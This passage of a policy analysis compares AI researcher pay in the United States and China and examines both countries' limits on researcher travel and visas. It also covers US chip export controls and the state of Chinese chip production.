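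The PPP rate is uncertain. Our World in Data's *PPP conversion factor for private consumption* explains that the World Bank extrapolates it from a price survey for 2021. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021* gives that survey's rate as 3.99, which would make the American multiple for the middle of the range 1.3. *Re-estimating the RMB’s Purchasing Power Parity* (Chen, Yu and Guo, 2025), by contrast, suggests that the World Bank may overstate Chinese prices, in which case yuan salaries are worth even more than the table shows.

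National average prices also poorly reflect what AI researchers pay. About 85% of job postings at leading American labs are in San Francisco, while 63% of the Chinese postings that Wu and colleagues examined list Beijing. Both cities are expensive for their countries, so the two errors partly cancel. PPP is also the wrong rate for money that a researcher saves in one country and spends in the other. Someone who works in California for ten years and then returns to China can exchange each saved dollar for 6.7 yuan, which will buy about twice as much in China as the dollar would have bought in the United States.

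Shares could matter more than any of this. It is unclear how much of the $350,000, if any, is in shares. If a junior American researcher received another $350,000 a year in shares and DeepSeek's juniors received none, the American package would be worth 2.3 times the middle of the DeepSeek range, even at the PPP rate.

### Shares and senior pay

Fortune (2026), citing figures in the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. After inflation, that is seven times what Google paid in stock in 2003, the year before it went public, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Anthropic's compensation costs are similar, averaging $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one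 quarter*, which cites the company's updated prospectus.

These averages cover everyone from researchers to sales staff, and a small group can raise them a lot. If a tenth of OpenAI's employees received $10 million each in stock, the rest would have averaged about $560,000. Official visa data would not show how the money is divided. The government publishes the wage that American employers must state when they apply to hire a skilled foreign worker, but that figure leaves out stock, which is often the larger part of pay.

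Chinese companies pay their best specialists much more than the DeepSeek figures suggest. Annual packages for elite specialists reach ¥20 million ($3.0 million at the market rate, or $5.9 million at the PPP rate), according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A start-up founder told Yicai that new PhD graduates from top labs at Peking University and Tsinghua can earn several million yuan a year in cash, stock and options. Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* mistakenly converts this to "millions of US dollars", but ¥3 million is about $450,000. An analyst at the research firm EIU, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's AI Talent Race* (2026), considers such packages outliers, which is consistent with DeepSeek's much lower range for juniors.

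### The bidding of 2025 and 2026

The highest offers go to very few people. Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left in September 2026 after a year, as Kabir notes. Packages this large normally pay out over several years, and people who leave early lose most of the unpaid portion, so the researcher probably received far less than the reported amount.

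In China, Wang reports, Guo Daya's pay at ByteDance could average ¥100 million a year, depending on how the company's stock options are valued. That was $14.7 million at the market exchange rate when the news came out, or about $29 million at the PPP rate. Meta's package, if spread over four years, was worth $250 million a year, about 17 times Guo's pay at the market rate. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that a Chinese robotics company has advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist, so ByteDance's offer is not unique in China.

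ByteDance has also spent more on the rest of its staff. It raised its 2025 bonus budget by 35% and its budget for pay rises by 150%, and lifted the pay range at every level, according to an internal email described in Yicai Global's *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%*. The 150% refers to the total set aside for rises, though some accounts reported it as the size of the rises themselves. If rises had previously cost 4% of the wage bill, they would now cost 10%. ByteDance has also given its AI team special stock options to stop people from leaving, according to Semafor.

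ByteDance had reason to worry about losing staff to Tencent, which has offered rivals' senior staff up to double their current pay, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese firms Bytedance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150% pay increases*. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year and that about 30 of them joined Tencent.

### Whether Chinese offers beat American ones

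The Financial Times report that counted more than thirty returnees from American labs also contains a striking claim: Chinese offers now beat American ones after tax and living costs. Leaving tax aside for a moment, a Chinese offer of Y yuan buys as much as an American offer of A dollars when

Y = 3.40 × A

The break-even offer is ¥1.19 million for a junior researcher on $350,000 and about ¥4.4 million for someone on Anthropic's average of $1.28 million. Tax lowers these figures somewhat. The top income tax rate is 45% in China and just over 50% in California (federal and state combined), so a very high earner needs about a tenth less than the formula gives.

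The claim could therefore easily be true for a new graduate from a top Chinese laboratory. An offer of ¥3 million buys as much in China as about $880,000 does in the United States. That is far more than the junior salary at OpenAI or Anthropic, though the gap narrows if the American offer includes a lot of stock. The claim could also be true for an experienced specialist whom ByteDance or Tencent particularly wants. A specialist offered ¥20 million would need almost $6 million in the United States to be able to buy as much.

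Even after adjusting for China's lower prices, most AI researchers there are probably paid less than those in the United States. A junior researcher on DeepSeek's middle salary is still slightly worse off than one at OpenAI, and few people get the exceptional packages. At the top, a Chinese company would have to pay ¥850 million a year to match the purchasing power of $250 million, more than eight times what ByteDance reportedly offered Guo.

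The claim is also less likely to hold for people who already work at an American lab than for people choosing their first job. Anthropic's shares rose so much in the first half of 2026 that revaluing notes linked to them produced a paper loss of about $80 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A researcher who joined before the rise would have to leave behind any shares not yet paid out, which are now worth more, while a graduate in Beijing has no such shares to lose.

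Epoch AI guesses that higher pay is part of why most Chinese AI researchers at American institutions stay there. This is plausible for people in industry, who can get shares in AI companies. But nearly half of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang found still in the United States were professors. Universities don't pay that much, so many people must have other reasons for staying.

### What a high price for experience could mean

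Companies would be unlikely to pay tens of millions of dollars for a person if they could get the same knowledge from published papers. A high premium for people who have run frontier training therefore suggests that practical know-how is scarce and moves with the people who have it. Guo's reported pay is about 95 times the middle of DeepSeek's junior pay range (both figures are in yuan). But Guo was a main author of the celebrated R1 research, so ByteDance may have been paying for scientific ability as much as for experience.

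High pay may also reflect how rich the companies are. OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 came to 46% of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 other technology companies before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. But the awards were worth about $6 billion at a company that investors reportedly valued at $830 billion, so they cost its owners only about 0.7% of the company. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, Mowshowitz reports, enough to cover its employees' compensation at the latest rate for about 19 years. Companies this rich can pay all their employees well, including those who have never worked on training a model.

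American labs may also pay more because they have more chips. Suppose a researcher finds a way to get 1% more out of a lab's computing power. If the lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, the improvement is worth $100 million a year. If it spends $1 billion, the improvement is worth $10 million. An American lab with ten times the chips of a Chinese lab could sensibly pay far more for the same person, even if that person's skills were no rarer in the United States than in China. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to compute, by Mowshowitz's count, so even small improvements are worth a great deal to it.

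Different observations would support each explanation.

| Observation | If know-how is scarce | If companies are rich | If chips make researchers more valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab employs two researchers with equally good papers, but only one has run large training jobs | The experienced one earns much more | They earn about the same | They earn about the same |
| A lab raises a lot of money but cannot buy more chips | Pay changes little | Pay rises for everyone, including sales staff | Pay changes little |
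| A lab gets many more chips | Pay rises mostly for people who have run large jobs | Pay changes little | Pay rises for good researchers in general |
| Many more people gain experience of large runs | The premium for experience falls | Pay changes little | Pay changes little |

Comparing the pay of two researchers at the same lab would be most useful, because the lab's wealth and chips would be the same for both. This requires individual pay and work histories, which labs don't publish. Comparing average pay at OpenAI and DeepSeek can't replace it, because the labs differ in wealth, chips and staff experience.

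An average of more than $1 million for all employees suggests that the companies' wealth explains a good part of American pay. Few new Chinese PhDs can have done much frontier training, so their large packages cannot be a reward for running it. An analyst at Hutong Research told ChinaTechNews that companies hire promising people early because they fear missing someone important, without a clear idea of what the recruits can do. An analyst at Eurasia Group, a consultancy, adds that people with exceptional mathematical and algorithmic ability have a very different market value from graduates who merely know established models. Both remarks suggest that Chinese companies pay a good deal for scientific talent.

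Tencent's hiring is better evidence that companies pay for know-how itself. The people it took from Seed included specialists in AI infrastructure and data engineering, who are seldom famous for papers but know how a large lab organises its training. Osawa, Liu and Yang write in *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up* that Tencent had seemed to be sitting out the race in China to develop the best models. It therefore probably had a lot to learn from the people it hired. Even so, part of any doubled salary would compensate them for lost stock options and the risk of changing jobs.

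Pay for this experience also depends on how many companies can use it. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says that only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. With so few companies competing, one newcomer as rich as Tencent can push pay up sharply even if the number of experienced people stays the same.

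## Limits on researchers' movement on both sides

The Chinese and American governments both limit researchers' movement across their borders, so a lab can outbid its rivals for a researcher and still be unable to hire them. China mostly restricts departures, to stop people who know how to build advanced models from taking that knowledge abroad. Most American restrictions are on entry, and they fall most heavily on students and recent graduates, few of whom have worked on a frontier model.

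### China's exit controls

Nusca (2026) notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that Chinese authorities have for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives at state-owned companies. Their interest in private AI labs is newer. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Later that month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. Both stories relied on unnamed sources.

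The best-known case involves Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese export-control association, cites reports that in March 2026 the Chinese authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, despite the company's move. In April the authorities told Meta to undo the purchase.

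In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) described a broader system in which selected people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before they travel abroad. Nusca adds that the system covers founders, researchers and executives, though it's unclear whether rank or role decides who needs approval. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who need permission even for short trips. All of this again comes from unnamed sources, who expect the list to grow.

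The evidence is firmer for two published regulations. The first is State Council Order 837, on outbound investment, which was announced on 1 June and took effect a month later (Xinhua, *China unveils regulation on outbound investment*, 2026). It covers sending technical staff abroad and giving technical guidance there. *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读* (兰, 王 and 解, 2026) points out that the order also applies to individual residents, whereas the older rules dealt mainly with companies. A founder who wants to move to Singapore, as Manus did, therefore has to consider the rules on moving engineers as well as money.

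Order 841, on leaving and entering the country, followed on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text with a translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if two conditions hold:

1. The person has broken the rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters.
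2. The violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

The order sets no maximum length for such a ban. Officials must normally explain their reasons in writing, but Article 6 lets them say nothing if an explanation could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

These conditions don't match the system Bloomberg describes. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed Order 841, write that it creates no general approval system and that nobody may lose the right to leave solely because of their job or employer. Bloomberg's sources say people need permission because they are important, even if they have broken no rule. If both accounts are right, the approval system must rest on some other authority, perhaps unpublished instructions to companies. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) reports that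 China's internet regulator has said only that the new border rules target illegal activity and not ordinary travellers, which neither confirms nor denies the approval system.

The published rule could still apply to many people. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation might count as a transfer of controlled technology. They single out AI developers and urge particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. An engineer at a Chinese lab can't easily know which remarks abroad would break the rules, and may decide not to travel.

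### American visas, fees and screening

The main American measure aimed at Chinese researchers is *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), which suspended the entry of certain Chinese students and researchers to keep sensitive technology from China's military. According to Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, it covers student (F) and exchange-visitor (J) visas, except for undergraduate study. Consular officers refuse applicants who have studied at, worked for, done research for or taken money from an organisation that "implements or supports" China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users.

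The proclamation doesn't list the organisations. Students from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have been refused visas, according to 知识分子's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article from a Chinese science magazine. In June 2026 the Pentagon published a new list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba, which has sued to be removed, and Baidu. Chodorow Law Offices expects visa officers to use the list. Someone who has spent two years working on Qwen at Alibaba may now be unable to start a doctorate at Stanford.

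Since 2025 the Trump administration has added limits on students from many countries. Applicants must make their social media accounts public, and visa officers look harder at Chinese applicants in "critical fields". A rule published in July 2026 would have limited students to a fixed stay of at most four years, but a federal court blocked it on 14 September, before it took effect, as 中国侨网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026) reports. In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each graduate who applies to work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and another $30,000 for an extension. OPT lets foreign graduates in science and engineering work in the United States for up to three years, and many use the time to find an employer who will sponsor a longer visa.

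That longer visa is usually the H-1B, for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, and courts have disagreed about it since. A judge in Washington upheld the fee in December, and that decision is on appeal (NPZ Law Group's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again* describes the conflict). In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump nevertheless extended the fee in September for another year (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

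The $100,000 fee mattered less to AI labs than its size suggests. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally applied to people hired from abroad and not to those who changed from a student visa while in the United States. A lab could therefore hire a new Berkeley PhD on a student visa without paying the fee, but would generally have to pay it for an engineer living in Beijing. Spread over a three-year visa, the fee comes to about $33,000 a year, roughly a tenth of a junior researcher's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic and under 3% of Anthropic's average compensation. It would be a much greater burden for a start-up with little money.

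DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit on H-1B visas, including those for people with advanced American degrees. Employers would then pay the same fee to sponsor a graduate of an American university as to sponsor an engineer from China.

American labs also screen their own staff. The Financial Times reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of employees and recruits because they feared Chinese espionage. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so a lab may need a licence first. Permanent residents are exempt. The labs don't publish figures on vetting or licensing, so it is unknown how often either keeps a Chinese researcher away from a training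 run.

The table gives the latest known status of each measure in late 2026.

| Measure | Basis | Status | Main purpose or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: approval for trips by selected AI staff and some relatives | Unnamed sources | Reportedly in use | Keeps know-how in |
| China: outbound investment rules (Order 837) | Published law | In force since 1 July | Keeps know-how in |
| China: exit bans for technology violations (Order 841) | Published law | In force since 15 September | Keeps know-how in |
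| US: Proclamation 10043 | Published order | In force | Keeps people out |
| US: closer checks on student visa applicants | Government policy | In force | Keeps people out |
| US: four-year limit on student stays | Published rule | Blocked in court | Would make long degrees harder to finish |
| US: $70,000 charge for OPT | Proposed rule | Proposed in October | Would push graduates out |
| US: $100,000 H-1B fee | Published order | Extended to September 2027, but blocked in court | Would keep people out |
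| US: $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposed rule | Proposed in August | Would keep people out and push graduates out |
| US: vetting of lab staff | Unnamed sources | Reportedly in use | Keeps know-how in |

### How the limits affect a career

Under China's published rules, a student who finishes a first degree at Beihang and wants to do AI research would normally be free to leave, because they know no secrets. But the United States may well bar them from taking a doctorate there under Proclamation 10043. If they stay in China, join a leading lab and become good at training large models, American companies will want them more and the Chinese government will be less willing to let them go. Both countries' rules make this student more likely to stay in China, probably for their whole career.

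Chinese students from universities without military links can still go to the United States, and they have a new reason to go early. Bloomberg concluded that China's travel limits might make people with international ambitions choose between China and a foreign career while they are still junior. If they wait until they are 30 and prominent, they may no longer be free to leave. China could therefore lose some of its most ambitious young researchers, but only if American visa officers let them in.

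The rules that matter most to a Chinese citizen finishing an American doctorate are ones that courts have blocked or officials have only proposed. Doctorates commonly take longer than four years, so a four-year limit would make students apply for an extension partway through. The OPT charge would fall when graduates are choosing between jobs in the United States and China. Frontier labs could afford to cover such costs if the rules let them, but a university might not want to pay $70,000 for a former student to work for another employer.

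Senior researchers face different rules in the two countries. One at DeepSeek may need permission to go on holiday, while one at OpenAI can resign and move to China, as Yao Shunyu did before joining Tencent. American trade-secret law forbids taking documents or revealing confidential methods, but researchers who leave keep the judgement they gained from seeing hundreds of experiments. American policy therefore restricts people with little know-how to take abroad more tightly than those with the most.

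China's controls probably reduce informal exchange most by making conference visits harder. Besides the approvals, Article 3 of Order 841 makes anyone who writes a letter of invitation responsible for its accuracy, and officers can ask travellers for electronic data to check why they are going. The American proclamation doesn't cover ordinary visitor visas. Chinese researchers who don't travel can still get conference papers, but they miss the conversations in which people mention what they tried and why it failed.

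Limits on researchers' movement probably hurt Chinese labs more than American ones. American labs are more secretive, so when researchers from the two countries meet, the Chinese researchers have more to learn.

Researchers who return to China have to consider both governments. A Chinese citizen who leaves Google to run a team in Beijing, along with their spouse and children, may lose the freedom to visit the United States or move back there. Even a short visit to China carries some risk. Article 4 of Order 841 allows China to bar citizens from leaving for six months to three years from the day they return if their illegal activities abroad harmed national security or interests. Ordinary work for an American lab shouldn't qualify, but a cautious researcher might still avoid the trip. Article 4 doesn't cover researchers who have become American citizens, though CISTEC notes that China can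 also stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case.

### Measured effects

The change in student numbers is the only effect of these limits that anyone has measured reasonably well. According to 知识分子, the number of Chinese graduate students in the United States fell 17% between the 2019–20 and 2025–26 academic years, from about 137,000 to 114,000. The total including undergraduates and people on Optional Practical Training (OPT) fell from about 373,000 to 254,000.

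Proclamation 10043, which took effect at the start of this period, was probably not the main cause of the decline. It exempts undergraduates, yet the number of Chinese undergraduates fell by half, from about 148,000 to 75,000. If the proclamation had been the main cause, the number of graduate students should have fallen faster. Something else must have deterred many students, possibly the pandemic, the cost, bad relations between the two countries or better universities in China. The comparison is imperfect because more undergraduates pay their own way, which makes them more sensitive to cost. The proclamation could also have done serious damage at a few technical universities without much effect on the national total.

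The effect of the newer limits is also hard to separate from other causes. The College Fix's *Indian, Chinese student visas cut in half under Trump* (2026) reports that student visas fell by half for the two largest countries of origin. UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) covers an autumn 2026 survey of 809 American institutions. The institutions blamed visa applications and travel restrictions, but also costs and competition from other countries. Research money has become scarcer too, and universities won't admit doctoral students they can't fund, whatever the visa rules. New federal funding at MIT fell by more than 20% in a year, and 42 leading research universities took in 11% fewer new doctoral students.

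India is a useful comparison because the proclamation doesn't apply to its citizens. The number of Indian graduate students fell by about 34% in a year. In 2025–26, the total number of Indian students fell by 6% and the total number of Chinese students by 4%. Rules aimed at China can't explain the decline among Indians, which was at least as steep, so the recent losses probably come mostly from limits and conditions that affect everyone.

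These figures cover every subject, and there are none for AI alone. A rough calculation shows how much the loss of students could have contributed to China's rising retention rate. About 3,700 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors worked in the United States in 2025. If that number was smaller by the same proportion as the number of graduate students, the United States was missing

3,700 × (137/114 − 1) ≈ 750 authors

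If all 750 stayed in China, they would make up about 5% of the roughly 14,600 Chinese-origin authors at the conference, so without the fall in student numbers China's retention rate would have been 64% instead of 69%. The rate was 34% in 2019, so the fall in student numbers accounts for about 5 points of the 35-point rise. Numbers may have fallen more among AI students than among others, but even a fall twice as large would account for only about 13 points, and visa limits caused only part of the fall.

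The damage may grow, however. Students who gave up on the United States in 2025 or 2026 would mostly have finished their doctorates after 2030, so their absence has hardly begun to affect American labs. In UPI's survey, 95% of institutions thought students would probably consider other countries if the government limited OPT. This forecast comes from institutions that want to keep the programme, but a charge of $70,000 would surely have some effect.

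There is no comparable count of the researchers China's exit controls have kept from leaving or discouraged from returning. The controls can't have caused much of the rise in retention, because most of the rise came before 2025 and Bloomberg dates the approvals at private firms to the beginning of 2026. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment study, said in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, and the timing supports this.

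Whether the controls help China depends on how many returnees they deter. At the rate estimated from Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, about 65 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors return from the United States each year. If a fifth of them stayed away for fear of losing their freedom to travel, China would lose 13 researchers a year. To offset that loss, the controls would have to keep 13 equally valuable people from leaving. They might do so, since one core member of DeepSeek's team may know more about training than a dozen professors. But the controls, which are meant to protect Chinese methods, could also slow the arrival of American methods by deterring returnees.

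A similar calculation counts against American limits on students. Turning away a group like the one Sheehan and Zhuang followed would have excluded about nine people who stayed in the United States for each one who took skills to China. Today's students may be more willing to return, which would lower that ratio. The proclamation's stated purpose is to keep technology from China's military, and a government might accept a heavy loss of talent for that. The limits make much less sense as a way to protect methods for training frontier models, because doctoral students at American universities rarely see those methods.

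## Access to chips and what compute buys in research

Governments can control the spread of chips more easily than the spread of researchers' skills, and since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. By several measures, American labs and their backers now have around ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. A Chinese lab can still gather enough chips for one large training run, but it can do far fewer of the experiments that show what to put into that run.

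### The gap at four levels

The national figures in the table come from *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by the American think tank RAND. The investment plans come from Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a congressional committee in April. The comparison of labs and the training estimates for o1, R1 and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI.

| Level | United States | China | Ratio |
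|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute, 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Investment per company per year | $162 billion (average of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2026) | $18 billion (Alibaba's three-year plan) | 9 |
| Labs' spending on compute, 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined | Over 10 |
| Training compute, early reasoning models | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (OpenAI's o1) | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek's R1) | 10 |
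| Training compute, large models | Over 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok-3, February 2025) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (V4-Pro, April 2026) | Over 10 |

These ratios are approximate. RAND rounds its own 6.4 up to "roughly 10 times". MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies, and Alibaba or ByteDance can buy much more compute than either. Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a "speculative guesstimate" and thinks Grok-3 was probably inefficient for its size. Still, the estimates use quite different data, and all of them show a large American lead.

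It is less clear whether the lead is growing. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has widened, though not dramatically. It guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same, which would help explain why the capability lag has also stayed about the same. The investment plans suggest the gap will widen, because companies that spend nine times as much will eventually own far more chips.

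A tenfold gap doesn't stop a Chinese lab from training one good model. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports estimates that China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips in 2024. Nvidia had weakened most of them to comply with American rules. Even if it took ten of them to replace one H100, that year's imports could have completed ten training runs of V4-Pro's size in four weeks. RAND compares China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but has little capacity left to produce in volume or try new products.

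### Export controls since 2022

American controls on AI chips began in October 2022. According to RAND, errors in the first rule let Nvidia sell China slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800, which made DeepSeek's rise possible. Tighter rules followed in late 2023, but Nvidia could sell a weaker chip, the H20, without a licence until April 2025. That July, Nvidia announced it would get licences for the H20.

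The Trump administration then agreed to allow sales of the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. Officials now review such exports case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

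Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and officials approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). At 40% of their theoretical speed, 150,000 H200s would take 19 days to do 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the compute used to train V4-Pro.

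Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The approval records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

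American reluctance to sell chips can't fully explain China's shortage in 2026. Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to unnamed people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips instead, as eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) noted in January. Part of the shortage may therefore result from China's own wish to become independent of Nvidia.

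### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai in July, reports that the labs' frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia.

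American rules long did little to restrict renting chips abroad, because a company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia doesn't import anything. The legality of buying chips through a foreign subsidiary was less certain. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI firms had acquired Blackwell chips this way without a licence. On 31 May the US government confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

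A rule that took effect on 19 November covers renting too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. To get a chip's rating in these units, officials multiply its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is equivalent to

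12,000,000 / (2,250 × 16) ≈ 333 chips

At 40% of their theoretical speed, 333 B200s would need just over a year for a training run of V4-Pro's size. They could finish a trial run 1% of that size in under four days. The rule therefore threatens large training runs much more than small experiments, which a lab could spread over several data centres. The rule counts data centres together if their network lets them work as one, so splitting a large run between them would not avoid the threshold.

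Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule therefore can't explain anything about 2026 models, but it could hurt Chinese labs badly in 2027 if officials refuse most applications. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Smuggling probably adds less computing power than renting. Blablová and Rahman estimate that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled into China in 2024, a few per cent of the number it imported legally, though the smuggled chips were faster than the legal ones. Smuggling and renting can also overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors are investigating it on suspicion that it diverted advanced chips to China, according to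 ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

### Chips made in China

Chinese factories can't yet make enough good chips to replace the missing ones. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells them, and American pressure has kept them out of China. So Chinese factories have to print each layer in several steps with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than 50% of the chips from SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

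AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. But news of the plan had leaked in July, and RAND reports that Chinese firms stockpiled enough for the next few years. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, plans to use money from its stock market listing to make more memory, including high-bandwidth memory.

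Huawei has also relied on a stockpile of dies to make its processors. RAND estimates that TSMC made about 3 million of them for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company in breach of export rules. They were enough to match about a million H100s, but the stockpile shrinks as Huawei builds processors from it.

RAND also estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, then China's leading chip. Blablová and Rahman list a speed of 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the 910C, which gives almost the same number:

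100,000 × 2,250 / 752 ≈ 299,000

This assumes that both clusters run at the same share of their theoretical speed, and large Huawei clusters have tended to do poorly on this measure. If the B200s reached 40% and the Huawei chips 30%, matching the B200s would take about 400,000 Huawei chips. Even 300,000 would draw around 210 megawatts by the power ratings in the same list, compared with 100 for the B200s. Engineers would also have three times as many chips to connect and more failures to handle.

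Software also makes Huawei's chips harder to use. Researchers run training code on Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, which is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers describe CANN as unstable and badly documented, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them convert their code. Chan reports that Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR is more compatible with CUDA, which should reduce this work.

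Chinese chips have certainly improved. The best foreign chips were about ten times as fast in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025. But foreign chips are improving too. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, has grown by about 24% a year in China and 13% elsewhere. The B200 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C, and at these rates it would take

ln 2.5 / ln(1.24 / 1.13) ≈ 10 years

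to close the gap. Blablová and Rahman's suggestion that China might draw level in the next generation of chips looks far too optimistic. At the Shanghai conference in 2026, people who work with Huawei's chips still described them as about two generations behind.

The number of chips is rising faster. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its 950PRs in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned 500,000 chips, according to Chan. If each were as fast as an H100, which is a generous assumption, together they would equal about 550,000 B200s. American companies are putting hundreds of thousands of AI chips into single data centres, so this output would fill one or a few of them. Chinese chips took 41% of China's market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. But part of that change came from rules that stopped Nvidia from selling its best products there.

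Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects as many as 8,192 chips so that they work almost like one computer. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models, and a less effective way to lower the cost of running them for users.

Few large models have been the product of Chinese chips alone. Of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90% used Western hardware for training, Blablová and Rahman found. The main known exceptions are these:

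| Model | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5 (January 2024) | Chinese | Reportedly all training |
| iFLYTEK's Spark X1, a reasoning model (2025) | Chinese | Reportedly all training |
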